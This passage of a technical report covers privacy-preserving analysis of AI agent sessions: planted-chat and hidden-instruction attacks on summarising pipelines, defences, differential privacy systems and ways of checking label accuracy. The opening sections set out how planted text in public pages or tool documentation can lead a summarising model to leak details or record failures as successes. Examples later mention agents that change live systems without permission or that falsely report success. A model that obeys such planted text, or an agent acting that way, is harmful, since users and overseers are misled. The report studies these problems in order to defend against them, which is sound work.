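Such attacks are likely to be difficult. The attacker can't choose which sessions will read a public page, and those sessions may have little in common with the target's. The planted text is also a small part of a long log, and some newer models resist it well. Distorting the results would probably be easier than extracting a secret. For example, the maker of an unreliable tool could hide text in its documentation that leads the summarising model to record failures as successes. Anthropic treats planting chats to skew a study as a research integrity problem rather than a privacy problem, but it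 would be just as damaging for research on agent behaviour.

### Defences

**Fixed answer categories** limit how much a planted record can extract. A choice among 333 labels carries at most $\log_2 333 \approx 8.4$ bits, while the random keys in the coding test contain about 124 bits, so a label can't reveal a key. A label can still reveal a disease or a type of project. If a provider releases only categories with at least 100 users, an attacker can put 99 accounts in one category and check whether the target's session makes the category appear. Annamalai and colleagues raise a similar concern about OpenAI's usage studies, which use predefined labels and publish only results covering at least 100 users, but didn't build the attack. Planted text can also change which label a model chooses. When Pandey and Bhujang restricted the model's output to fixed forms, the attacks still succeeded 12%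 of the time for labels and 16% for summaries.

**Limiting each account to one record** would force an attacker who needs 49 planted records to control 49 accounts. That is a nuisance, but the networks that Anthropic has found could easily do it. The limit also doesn't stop text that enters through other people's sessions. To address that, the pipeline could also limit how many sessions in a cluster may have read the same page, file or message.

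**Removing near-duplicates** works against careless attackers. Exact matching isn't enough, because the disguised attack varied the wording of each planted chat. Comparing meanings would catch more of them, but it could also remove genuine records, since those in the same cluster have similar meanings too. Comparing the original logs would probably work better, because logs from honest users with the same task should differ more than copies of one planted text do. The comparison would have to ignore text from a shared harness.

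Keeping tool output away from the summariser blocks the most direct route for planted instructions to reach it. Filters that look for such instructions are a poor substitute. Google's filter caught none of Shah's 32 attack texts when they were inside logs, and Microsoft's caught one, although both recognised the same texts when they were presented alone. Telling the model which text is untrusted helps only a little. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, it reduced the attack success rate for summaries from 38% to 31%.

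If the summariser can't read tool output, a program could still give it some evidence of whether actions worked, without passing on any free text. For the payroll session, the program could record that the query returned 212 rows and that the deployment command reported no error. Planted text might still reach the summariser if the agent repeats it in a reply or a later command, so the summariser should treat the agent's replies and commands as untrusted too.

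Annamalai and colleagues exploited the fact that a detail from one record can appear in the description of a whole cluster. Only one of the 50 chats in their planted clusters contained the disease. As a further check, a program could remove every specific detail that didn't occur in, say, 20 records from unrelated accounts, which would block the disease even in the disguised version. An attacker could respond by mentioning every disease on the list in the planted chats, but couldn't do the same with an unknown random key. Differential privacy is a more rigorous form of this protection, and a system that used it resisted the attack much better than the model-based auditor did.

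## Differential privacy for agent sessions

A minimum group size protects each record by requiring that it be grouped with others, but an attacker can meet the minimum with planted records. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the published results, even if an attacker wrote every other record.

Take a procedure $M$ that includes some randomness, and two data sets $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in that one contains an extra record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs $E$,

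$$\Pr[M(x)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E] + \delta$$

Epsilon limits how much a reader can learn about whether a particular record is in the data. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Tarnbrook's payroll session is in a release. If delta is zero, reading the release can change the odds by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$:

| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | The 50% suspicion could rise to |
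|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 25 | 72 billion times | almost 100% |

Delta is roughly the chance that this limit fails. It has to be very small, because a procedure that published each session in full with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition. With a delta of one in a million, it would publish about one session in a million.

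Differential privacy doesn't stop readers from learning general facts. If a release shows that agents often read payroll tables, a reader may conclude that Tarnbrook's agent does too, but they could have concluded the same without Tarnbrook's session in the data.

The usual way to satisfy the definition is to add random noise to counts. If one protected record can change the counts by at most $c$ in total, Laplace noise (a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak) needs a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,c/\varepsilon$. The noise doesn't grow with the number of records, so an error of 7 that would make a count of 10 useless hardly matters in a count of 10,000.

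### Urania, step by step

Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy was a poor fit for free-text descriptions. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that avoids the problem by never giving the final model any free text from users.

Like Anthropic's pipeline, the system begins with summaries and embeddings. It then finds the cluster centres with a private version of k-means, which adds enough noise that no single conversation can move a centre much. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.

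Next, it adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. For the payroll repair, these might be "payroll", "database", "debugging" and "deployment". The model can't choose the name `ledgerbridge` because it isn't on the list. The system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. Finally, a model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

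Three steps use the private data, and Liu and colleagues prove that their epsilons add up:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_{\text{centres}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sizes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{keywords}}$$

The steps' epsilons add up because each step can multiply the odds by at most $e$ to the power of its own epsilon, and multiplying those factors adds the exponents. Having more clusters doesn't increase the total, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster and so affects only one set of keyword counts.

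The model that writes the descriptions doesn't add to the total privacy loss either. It receives only noisy keywords, and processing an output that is already private can't reveal more about the underlying records. Hidden instructions in a conversation can influence which keywords the earlier model picks for that conversation, but this changes at most five counts by one each. The protection doesn't depend on the model obeying a prompt. However, the model that writes the descriptions can mislead readers. Given "payroll", "database" and "delete", it might report that agents deleted payroll databases when they actually deleted duplicate rows.

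The keyword list also has to be private. If the provider builds it from the same conversations, that step needs its own epsilon, which was 1 in the experiments.

### How much the noise removes

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many topics from a simplified version of Anthropic's pipeline also appeared in Urania's output. The epsilon totals below include the epsilon for the keyword list.

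| Total epsilon | Topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting, 5, gives a fairly weak guarantee, yet it loses nearly everything. This is mainly because the private clustering, with more noise, produces fewer usable centres and puts some of them where there are no conversations. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest.

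A model compared the two systems' summaries of the same conversations and chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. However, both kinds of summary averaged below 1.4 out of 5 in a separate test, so the model was mostly choosing between two poor descriptions.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a newer Google system, groups records by topic without private k-means. For each record, a model writes a summary and a few keywords, which can include library names and error codes. The system publishes a keyword only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. A model proposes topics from the published keywords, another model call sorts each summary into one of them, and the process repeats within each topic. On public collections of short texts, such as banking questions and news articles, CALLIOPE's descriptions matched their records much better than Urania's. It also worked better at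 very small epsilons, even though the comparison allowed Urania twice the total privacy budget.

Calliope degrades more gradually because too much noise leaves it with fewer keywords instead of misplaced clusters. If no keywords remain, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. These topics may look sensible even though none were learned from the data, so a plausible list is poor evidence that the method worked. Calliope also costs more, at about $175 compared with $40 for Urania on a data set of more than a million short requests. For agent sessions, the gap might be narrower because only the first step reads the whole session and the repeated sorting uses summaries.

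### Urania on Gemini image requests

Google used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images in early 2026 (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*). The researchers produced roughly 800 clusters, such as "Generate Realistic Bag Visuals for E-Commerce", and answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, without looking at any images or individual prompts. They found, for example, that nearly 80% of the conversations in the social and viral clusters involved pictures of people.

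The total epsilon was at most 0.04, with delta at zero, which is far stricter than anything in the 2025 experiments. Random sampling probably accounts for much of the difference. If each conversation has a chance $q$ of entering the sample and nobody outside knows which ones did, a procedure with epsilon $\varepsilon$ on the sample has a smaller epsilon for the whole population:

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\!\left(1 + q\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\right)$$

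At a hypothetical sampling rate of one in 1,000, an epsilon of 3.7 falls to about 0.04. Large providers that analyse only a small share of their traffic can therefore offer strong privacy guarantees without adding enough noise to ruin the results.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues treat their results as directional because they couldn't check the model's classifications against the conversations. The analysis also used only the text of prompts, so if someone uploaded two pictures and wrote "make this look like this", the system would have had little information about what the person wanted. An agent session that begins with "fix this" and a folder of files poses the same problem.

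### The planted-chat attack against Urania

Annamalai and colleagues ran their planted-chat attack against a deliberately vulnerable version of Urania whose keyword list was the list of possible diseases. The table shows the share of the attacker's confident answers that were correct.

| System attacked | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urania, epsilon 25 | 51% | 15% | 35% | 48% |
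| Urania, epsilon 50 | 100% | 71% | 58% | 65% |
| Local copy of Anthropic's pipeline | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Noise can put a disease in a cluster's description even when no conversation in the cluster mentions one, so an attacker who finds a disease in Urania's output can't be sure that the target has it.

Still, these epsilons give very weak guarantees. An epsilon of 25 would allow an attacker's odds to rise from one in a billion to about 72 to 1 in favour. Annamalai and colleagues chose such large values mainly for comparison with the model-based auditor, and say that real deployments typically don't use them. The results show that this attack was less reliable, but a cleverer one might do better without violating the guarantee.

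A small epsilon would also rule out the cleverer attacks. At an epsilon of 1, no attack could change the odds between two possible diseases by more than a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, except with the small probability that delta allows. The exponent is 2 because swapping one record for another means removing one and adding one. An attacker can still distort a study's findings by planting chats, since thousands of planted records can move a count by thousands.

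### One session, one user or one company

All the guarantees so far protect one conversation. A company that uses agents may have thousands of sessions, and they may all contain the same secret.

In Calliope, with five keywords per record, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, a keyword is published only if its noisy count is above about 83. If `ledgerbridge`, the name of a private Tarnbrook tool, is a keyword in 500 of Tarnbrook's sessions, it will certainly be published, because the noise can't lower the count by more than about 83. The system would still satisfy its privacy guarantee, since removing any one of the 500 sessions would hardly affect the result.

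Group privacy describes how the guarantee weakens. Removing 200 sessions one at a time allows a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ at each removal, so with delta at zero

$$\Pr[M(x)\in E] \le e^{200\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x^{-200})\in E]$$

where $x^{-200}$ is the data without those sessions. An epsilon of 1 per session becomes 200 for the company, which is no protection at all. Even the 0.04 in the Gemini study becomes 8 for someone with 200 conversations. A nonzero delta grows too, and faster.

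The remedy is to cap how many sessions each company can contribute and add enough noise to hide all of a company's sessions. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that without a cap, no finite amount of noise would be enough. If each session adds at most one to a count and epsilon is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7 with a cap of 5 sessions and about 283 with a cap of 200.

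A low cap discards data, but it can still give a more precise result. Suppose that 900 companies have 10 sessions each, 100 companies have 500 each, and agents change a live system in 5% of all sessions:

| Cap per company | Sessions kept | Share from the 100 large companies | Expected count | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 10% | 250 | 7 (3%) |
| 200 | 29,000 | 69% | 1,450 | 283 (20%) |
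| 500 | 59,000 | 85% | 2,950 | 707 (24%) |

The cap of 5 gives the smallest relative error, but the result describes something close to the typical company instead of the typical session. If large companies let their agents change live systems far more often than small ones do, the capped figure will be precise but much too low as an estimate for all sessions.

Choosing the cap can itself leak information. Suppose a provider sets it at the 83rd percentile of sessions per company, and an attacker can arrange for the target to be analysed alongside 82 fake companies with one session each and 17 with 200 each. The target then ranks 83rd, so the cap equals its exact number of sessions. Cheu and colleagues describe an attack like this on their own system's settings. They prevent it by privately estimating the percentile on a random part of the data that the main analysis doesn't use.

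Company-level protection also makes Urania's losses harder to accept. With a cap of five sessions, the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested gives each company an epsilon of 25, and the planted-chat attack still partly worked at that level. An epsilon of 1 per company would leave 0.2 per session for the whole pipeline. Calliope has produced usable topics at 0.1, so 0.2 may be achievable, but Cohen and colleagues haven't yet tested Calliope's performance with a guarantee that covers a whole person.

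A company-level guarantee also depends on grouping accounts correctly. If 45 Tarnbrook employees use personal plans and the pipeline treats them as unrelated, an epsilon of 1 per account becomes an epsilon of 45 for the company as a whole.

### Tool names and sequences of actions

Agents have one advantage over chat here because much of what they do already has a public name. A provider could build Urania's keyword list from the manuals of common programs and the tools built into popular harnesses. Such a list reveals nothing about customers, so it uses none of the privacy budget. The provider could then pick the keywords with an ordinary parser instead of a model that might follow hidden instructions.

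But five keywords is a tight limit for a long session. If an agent ran 30 different programs and the pipeline kept five at random, it would keep `psql` one time in six. Raising the limit to 30 would keep every name but require six times as much noise, so the relative error would be about the same. It would be better to rank the list so that database changes, deletions and deployments come before `grep` and `echo`. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the choice depends only on the session.

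Answers to fixed questions carry more information than program names, and they are just as easy to count privately. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions that analysts want to answer, has a model sort every record into matching categories, and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. Because the table preserves relationships between columns, an analyst could use it to estimate how often agents that changed a live system had asked permission first. At an epsilon of 1, answers from the table were correct for 63% of test questions about WildChat, compared with 6% for Urania's output. SHIP was designed for this kind of test, so some advantage was inevitable. Its accuracy was no better at an epsilon of 10 (59%), which suggests that noise was not the main source of error.

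Sequences are much harder to publish with differential privacy. Chen and colleagues also created 10,000 artificial chat sessions that moved between topics, and tried to publish the path each session took. Even at an epsilon of 10, the result over-represented short paths and lost the long ones. The system treated each complete path as its own category, and most long paths were too rare to survive, although the topics in them were common. The same method would do far worse on a trajectory of 140 steps.

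Counting short pieces of the path would probably work better. With 20 broad activities, such as "search files" and "run tests", there are 400 possible pairs of consecutive steps but 3.2 million possible sequences of five. A pipeline could count up to ten different pairs per session and up to five sessions per company. One company could then change the counts by a total of up to 50, and at an epsilon of 1 the noise added to each count would have a standard deviation of about 71. A pair that appeared in 2,000 sessions would be easy to distinguish from the noise, but one that appeared in 30 would not. Together, the counts would form a noisy workflow graph.

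Pairs also don't capture relationships between distant steps. If an agent runs the tests, edits three files and then deploys, no pair connects the tests to the deployment. When that order matters, a program can check for it in each session and report yes or no, which requires one count instead of millions.

### People who appear in many customers' sessions

A guarantee that covers Tarnbrook also covers Miriam Osei, an employee in its payroll log, as long as only Tarnbrook's sessions mention her. Removing all of Tarnbrook's sessions would remove every mention of her, so a release can reveal no more about her than about the company.

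Company-level differential privacy doesn't cover someone who appears in many companies' sessions. Suppose a sales representative has emailed 3,000 customer companies, all of which use agents to sort their mail. With an epsilon of 1 per company, the representative's epsilon could be as high as 3,000. Limiting how much each account or company contributes doesn't change that, because none of these records belongs to the representative.

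In principle, a provider could cap the number of sessions that mention each outsider. It would first have to identify everyone named in every session and match the names across customers, which would create a more sensitive database than the one it was protecting. The payroll session would also count towards the caps of 212 people. A public vocabulary is a more practical defence, because a name outside the vocabulary can't appear, however many sessions contain it. This protection comes from the vocabulary rather than the noise, so it fails for anyone whose name is included, such as the maker of a well-known tool.

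### What secure hardware adds

Differential privacy protects people from readers of the release, but it doesn't stop the provider's staff from opening the logs or secretly running the analysis without the noise. Secure hardware called a trusted execution environment addresses both problems. It is a protected area of a processor that encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it, and it can prove to outsiders which program is running.

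Google uses this approach in Recorder, a voice-recording app for its Pixel phones. Cheu and colleagues describe a system in which the phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy listing the programs allowed to process it. A key service, itself running in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to those programs. Inside the protected hardware, a small model sorts each transcript into a topic, and another program counts the topics and adds the noise. Google publishes the code and records the approved versions in a public log, so outsiders can check that every route from the raw transcripts to the results includes differential privacy. The system also limits how many times it can use each upload, which prevents an analyst from repeating a question until the noise averages out.

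Analysts can change the model's question freely. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that even a question designed to single out one user would produce only a noisy count. It describes the guarantee in Recorder as an epsilon of 1 per user, but Cheu and colleagues treat each upload as the protected unit. The two guarantees are the same only if a user contributes a single upload to a release. The system's planned support for weekly or per-user limits is meant to remove that condition.

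The hardware also has weaknesses. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might learn something from the length of encrypted data, program timing or memory access patterns. They also assume that the chip maker isn't working with the operator. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) qualifies the promise of confidentiality by noting known attacks on current hardware. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes adding cryptographic protection to reduce reliance on any single party.

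Scale is another obstacle. According to Tandon, Google's production systems still ran a 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors, and models above 20 billion parameters were still a challenge. The production systems handled up to about 100,000 inputs per batch, but agent sessions with tens of thousands of tokens would need far more computation. A 4-billion-parameter model may also be too small to judge reliably what happened in them.

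The larger difference from Recorder is that a phone can encrypt a transcript before Google receives it, while an agent's provider has usually processed the whole session already, because its model needed the text to do the work. Protecting only the later analysis would leave any ordinary copies within the provider's reach, so the agent's model would have to run in secure hardware too. Google has built a service of this kind, Private AI Compute, in which administrators can't access the running programs. Combining such a service with private analysis could let a provider study customers who forbid it to keep readable logs. The provider would still have to choose the unit of protection, such as a session or a company, because the hardware will enforce either guarantee.

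## Checking accuracy when nobody may read the sessions

Secure hardware can prove that a provider ran the approved program, but not that the program labelled the sessions correctly. A person would usually check a label by reading the session, but the privacy rules forbid this. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its account of the spring 2026 pilot with outside researchers that this makes mislabelled conversations hard to catch.

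Anthropic's own researchers partly address the problem by revising their questions many times over several weeks. This should catch questions that produce nonsense, but is much less likely to catch plausible but wrong clusters. Researchers who stop revising once the results look sensible may also be choosing the version that matches their expectations.

Even if people could read agent sessions, that might not be enough to check accuracy. Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. Analysts therefore have to combine several indirect checks.

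### Artificial sessions with known answers

The 94% accuracy figure from 2024 came from artificial chats whose topics the testers had chosen in advance. Such a test can show that a pipeline recovers known topics, but not how well it performs on real traffic, because chats that a model writes about one assigned subject are usually tidier than real ones.

With agents, a tester can improve the test by building a mock payroll system, filling it with fictional employees and letting a real agent repair it, instead of asking a model to invent a transcript. A program records which tables the agent read and whether the deployment worked, so the correct answers don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the log.

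The tester can also change one fact at a time, such as whether the developer approves the database query before or after the agent runs it. If the model labels both versions "asked first", the permission facet doesn't work. A pass is weaker evidence that it does work, since the test includes only the complications the tester thought of.

### Public sessions that anyone may read

A provider can also run its pipeline on public data and compare the labels with the original text. WildChat is the usual choice for chats. *ShareChat* (2025), which presents another chatbot dataset, describes WildChat as about a million conversations from people who agreed to share their logs in exchange for free access to ChatGPT.

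Public data on agents is newer and much smaller. The main source with full text is SWE-chat, which Baumann and colleagues collected from developers who use Entire's logging tool. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier version of SWE-chat with sessions that developers exported with the SpecStory tool and saved in public repositories. *SWE-Together* (2026) draws on other donated collections, including DataClaw. TraceLab, a collection started by Zhu and colleagues, contains no messages or tool contents.

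| Collection | Size | Contributors | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | About 1 million conversations | People who accepted free ChatGPT access | Labels for chats |
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions | 589 users, 707 public repositories | Labels against messages, tool calls and committed code |
| SpecStory exports | 14,789 sessions | Developers in 1,441 public repositories | Labels against messages and tool calls |
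| TraceLab | 8,058 sessions, 743,819 tool calls | 52 users of Claude Code and Codex | Counts, timings, and tool and program names |

None of these collections represents agent use in general. SWE-chat has no private company code, and about 16% of its sessions come from Entire's own repository. It also misses some failures, because the tool doesn't save a session if the developer abandons all of the agent's work. A model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were unrecorded failures that scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

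SWE-chat is still useful because people can label its sessions by hand. For each question, two annotators independently labelled 90 examples and then settled their disagreements. Ten more examples from an earlier practice round brought the total to 100 reference labels. The table shows how closely the annotators agreed with each other, and how closely the model Baumann and colleagues chose agreed with the reference labels. For success, the table gives an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement.

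| Question | Two people | Model and reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user push back against the agent's work? | 94% | 79% |
| What was the user asking for? | 76% | 76% |
| Which of four types of user was this? | 79% | 69% |
| How successful was the session, from 0 to 100? | 0.50 | 0.60 |

People agreed only moderately on success, so there may be no single right answer. The model's score of 0.60 comes mostly from comparing the model with the average of the two people's scores, which is steadier than either score alone, so the 0.60 doesn't show that the model judged success better than people did.

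The models' reported accuracy is probably a little high, because Baumann and colleagues tried 9 to 11 models and several prompts on each question and chose among them using the same 100 labels they used to measure accuracy. With only 100 labels, an accuracy of 76% also has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. They advise against taking the models' labels at face value and suggest using them to find sessions worth examining.

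Before studying about 4.5 million Claude.ai conversations from April 2025, Anthropic labelled part of WildChat by hand and revised its definitions and prompts until Claude and the human labellers agreed more than 80% of the time. If the final measurement used examples that had guided the revisions, agreement on new conversations would probably be lower. Hand-labelling a fresh set of conversations would make it possible to measure the difference.

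### Agreement with a stronger model

A provider can check accuracy without anyone reading private sessions by labeling them with both its usual model and a stronger one, then comparing the labels. For its June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on "the majority of sessions". That could be any share above half, so it offers little reassurance by itself.

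Comparing two models' answers can show that a label is unreliable, but not that it is correct. If the models answer a yes-or-no question differently in 20% of sessions, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. But if they agree in every session, they could both be right or both be making the same errors. For example, both might label a release successful because the agent falsely reported that it was.

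The more capable model may not be the better judge. When Baumann and colleagues had models sort users into four types, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the reference labels 57% of the time and the smaller GPT-5 mini 69%. Some of that gap could be chance, but the result is still a good reason to test the reference model against people before treating its answers as correct.

### Telemetry

Telemetry (facts that software logs automatically) can be used to check a classifier's labels without relying on a model's reading of the transcript. In the June 2026 study, more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code also had code changes in the logs. A program can make this comparison for every session and report only the totals.

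Checking accuracy without reading the sessions is much easier for agents than for chats. When somebody copies code from a chatbot into another program, the provider has no record of what happens next. A coding agent edits files through its harness, which can count the lines added and deleted.

The 90% figure doesn't measure how many sessions with code changes the label missed. Suppose a classifier labels 60,000 of 100,000 sessions as code work, and 54,000 of those show code changes. If 12,000 of the other sessions also show code changes, the label covers only 82% of the sessions in which code changed. Some of those 12,000 sessions may still be labelled correctly. The payroll repair, for example, could reasonably be labelled "operating software" even though the agent changed a line of code.

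The count of changed lines also doesn't show whether a change was a repair or a new feature, or whether it was any good. Logs of test results and deployment errors would help in judging its quality, but they wouldn't show whether Tarnbrook's bank accepted the next payroll file, because that happens outside the session.

Many of the most interesting labels, such as a user's expertise or underlying intent, have no independent record to check against. Anthropic rates expertise by how precisely the user gives directions, what they ask Claude to verify, and whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. An analyst can check whether users rated as experts get better results, but if a model judges both expertise and success from the same transcript, one misleading conversation can distort both ratings.

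People can do some of this checking on their own sessions. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), seven technical staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, supplied 5,305 of their own Claude Code transcripts. One model compressed the sessions, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR compared 34 of these estimates with estimates by staff, most of whom were judging their own sessions. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale.

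The comparison also showed a systematic error in the model, which usually gave longer times than people did. This was partly because it tended to count a session as successful when the user quit without complaining. It also judged each session separately, so it could count a failed attempt as a success even when the user had retried it in a new session.

As a second check, METR compared the model's estimates for one staff member with that person's daily count of committed lines, which explained about 46% of the variation in the estimates. This supports the estimates only loosely, because some lines take far longer to write than others.

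### Three outside studies

The pilot, which began in February 2026, tested whether outside researchers could study private conversations without reading them. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR received results from about 250,000 Claude Code sessions. The samples came from April and May 2026. METR's sample spanned the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare sessions from before and after it.

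The researchers wrote their own questions but couldn't revise them repeatedly on Claude data, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested the questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. They had one last chance to change the questions before the full run.

The Stanford group's finished paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), prints WildChat conversations with their labels so that readers can see how each definition works. One user wanted help inventing a destination for "reality shifting", an imaginative exercise. The label for the task's importance was "ephemeral", because the user could freely revise the ideas and a poor result would have had no real consequences. Such examples let readers challenge a definition, but they don't show how accurately the model applied it to Claude conversations.

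Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic notes that WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude conversations do. A question might look reliable on WildChat because difficult cases are rare there, then fail on Claude conversations where those cases are common.

WildChat was an even worse match for METR, whose questions were about coding agents. Chats are enough to test whether a question about the user's request is clear, but they don't include subagents or hundreds of tool results to practice on. SWE-chat would have been a closer match, but it first appeared in April 2026, two months after the pilot began.

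METR also compared Claude's time estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and Anthropic reports that the two were correlated. A correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right length, since estimates that were always three times too long would correlate perfectly with the real times. An error like that would distort a comparison between two Claude models only if it differed between them, for example if it grew as people gave newer models harder tasks. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's page on the pilot still described METR's write-up as unfinished.

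### Known labelling errors

The pilot's published guidance describes several ways open-ended clusters can mislead. In one example from Anthropic, the model is asked about each user's attitude to running. If it has to answer for every conversation, it may label someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking running, on the assumption that they prefer to sit still. The remedy is to allow "not applicable" as an answer, or to have a separate classifier select the relevant conversations first.

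Labels can also exaggerate harm. The prompt for naming clusters includes the words "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", which helps safety staff find abuse but biases research. A label can turn ordinary legal guidance into "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats into "overconfidence". The exaggeration can grow at each stage, because the model that names clusters works from summaries that may already be too severe. In agent sessions, an approved payroll query could end up in a cluster labeled "accessing sensitive employee records", which is literally true but suggests wrongdoing.

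As with topics, k-means can split one behaviour across several clusters when its wording varies between summaries. For example, it might separate "asked before querying the database" from "sought approval for data access".

K-means also assigns every record to a cluster, so it doesn't show how many records fit none of them. Baumann and colleagues clustered the English prompts in SWE-chat with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that can leave records unassigned. It found 20 clusters and left out 52.4% of the prompts. Single repositories dominated some of these clusters, but the clusters' general-sounding names didn't reveal this because the naming prompt required them to omit specific projects.

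A second run on the same data produces different clusters, so an analyst should check which findings appear in both. One way is to take pairs of sessions that were together in the first run and count how many are still together in the second. Counting all pairs that both runs treat alike is misleading, because nearly every pair is apart in both. With 1,000 equal-sized clusters, two random groupings would agree on 99.8% of pairs. A stable cluster can still have a wrong label if the model makes the same mistake each time.

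The 2024 accuracy figures don't show how accurate judgements about Claude's behaviour are, because those tests covered only topics. Topics are easier to check because the request usually states the topic, and a tester can create a chat from a known one. Whether Claude was overconfident depends on the correct answer and how much doubt was reasonable. A model could identify tax questions almost perfectly and still be unreliable at detecting overconfident tax advice.

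### Estimating how common a behaviour is

Anthropic advises using fixed categories to measure how common something is. This makes sense because a fixed category has the same definition in every run, so an analyst can measure its error rates and correct for them. An open-ended cluster has no stable definition to test, because its boundaries depend on the other sessions in the sample.

Let $R$ be the true rate of a behaviour, $s$ the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and $f$ the share of other sessions that it wrongly flags. The observed rate and the corrected estimate are

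$$R_{\text{obs}} = sR + f(1-R), \qquad \hat R = \frac{R_{\text{obs}}-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose that agents change a live system without asking in 1% of sessions, and that the classifier finds 95% of these cases but wrongly flags 2% of the other sessions. The measured rate will be 2.93%, almost three times the true one, and about two-thirds of the flagged sessions will be mistakes. Correcting for the classifier's error rates recovers the true rate: (2.93% − 2%) / (95% − 2%) = 1%.

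The correction works only if the error rates are accurate. If the analyst had estimated $f$ as 2.9% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be close to zero. A test on 100 ordinary sessions can't distinguish 2% from 2.9%, so the analyst needs thousands of test sessions for rare behaviours. The error rates also have to hold on private traffic, which is doubtful if the analyst measured them on sessions that differ from that traffic as much as WildChat differed from Claude conversations.

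A single accuracy figure isn't enough to correct the measured rate. In SWE-chat, the model classified about 46% of prompts as pushback and was right 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback. The true rate would be about 25% if all the mistakes were false alarms and about 67% if they were all missed cases. Baumann and colleagues therefore also publish which labels the model confused with each other.

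### A validation plan for the payroll session

The payroll repair needs a different check for each facet. The plan below is a proposal that combines the methods above.

| Facet | Main check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Human labels on SWE-chat, plus lines changed | Whether a repair followed by a release has one right label |
| Read personal data | Mock database that records the rows it returns | Personal details in files and free text |
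| Asked permission first | Paired sessions with approval before or after the query | Whether a vague "go ahead" covered that query |
| Changed a live system | Deployment logs from the harness | Whether a system called "production" was really live |
| Got the result it reported | Command errors compared with the closing reply | Whether the bank accepted the file |
| Developer's expertise | The developer's own answer | People may misjudge their own knowledge |

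The provider should write the definitions first, allow "can't tell" as an answer, and decide in advance how accurate each label has to be. For example, it might publish a permission rate only if the model correctly labels both sessions in at least 95% of the artificial pairs. The decisive step should appear at different points in sessions of different lengths, since a model that detects a query at step 5 may miss it at step 900.

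People would then label SWE-chat sessions, using one set to improve the prompts and another to measure accuracy. With 300 sessions in the second set, an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. A random sample would contain few sessions like Tarnbrook's, since network commands such as `ssh` and `curl` make up only 1.6% of SWE-chat's tool calls. The testers should therefore include more sessions that involve databases or remote systems and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

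For private sessions, a program would compare the labels with telemetry and report only the totals. It would report totals separately for short and long sessions, because a good average could hide a high error rate in the longest ones.

The last check would rely on the developer, who is already allowed to read the session. At the end of a small random sample of sessions, the harness could prompt the developer to report whether they had approved the query and whether the repair had worked. The developer would answer before seeing the model's labels, so that the labels couldn't influence the answers. The provider's program would compare the developer's answers with the model's labels and keep only the totals.

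Developers might ignore the questions or be reluctant to admit letting an agent read salaries without permission. There would also be few reported cases to test the classifier on. If 50 of 1,000 respondents reported an unapproved query and the classifier caught 45 of those cases, its estimated detection rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%.

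## What clustering has shown about agents in use

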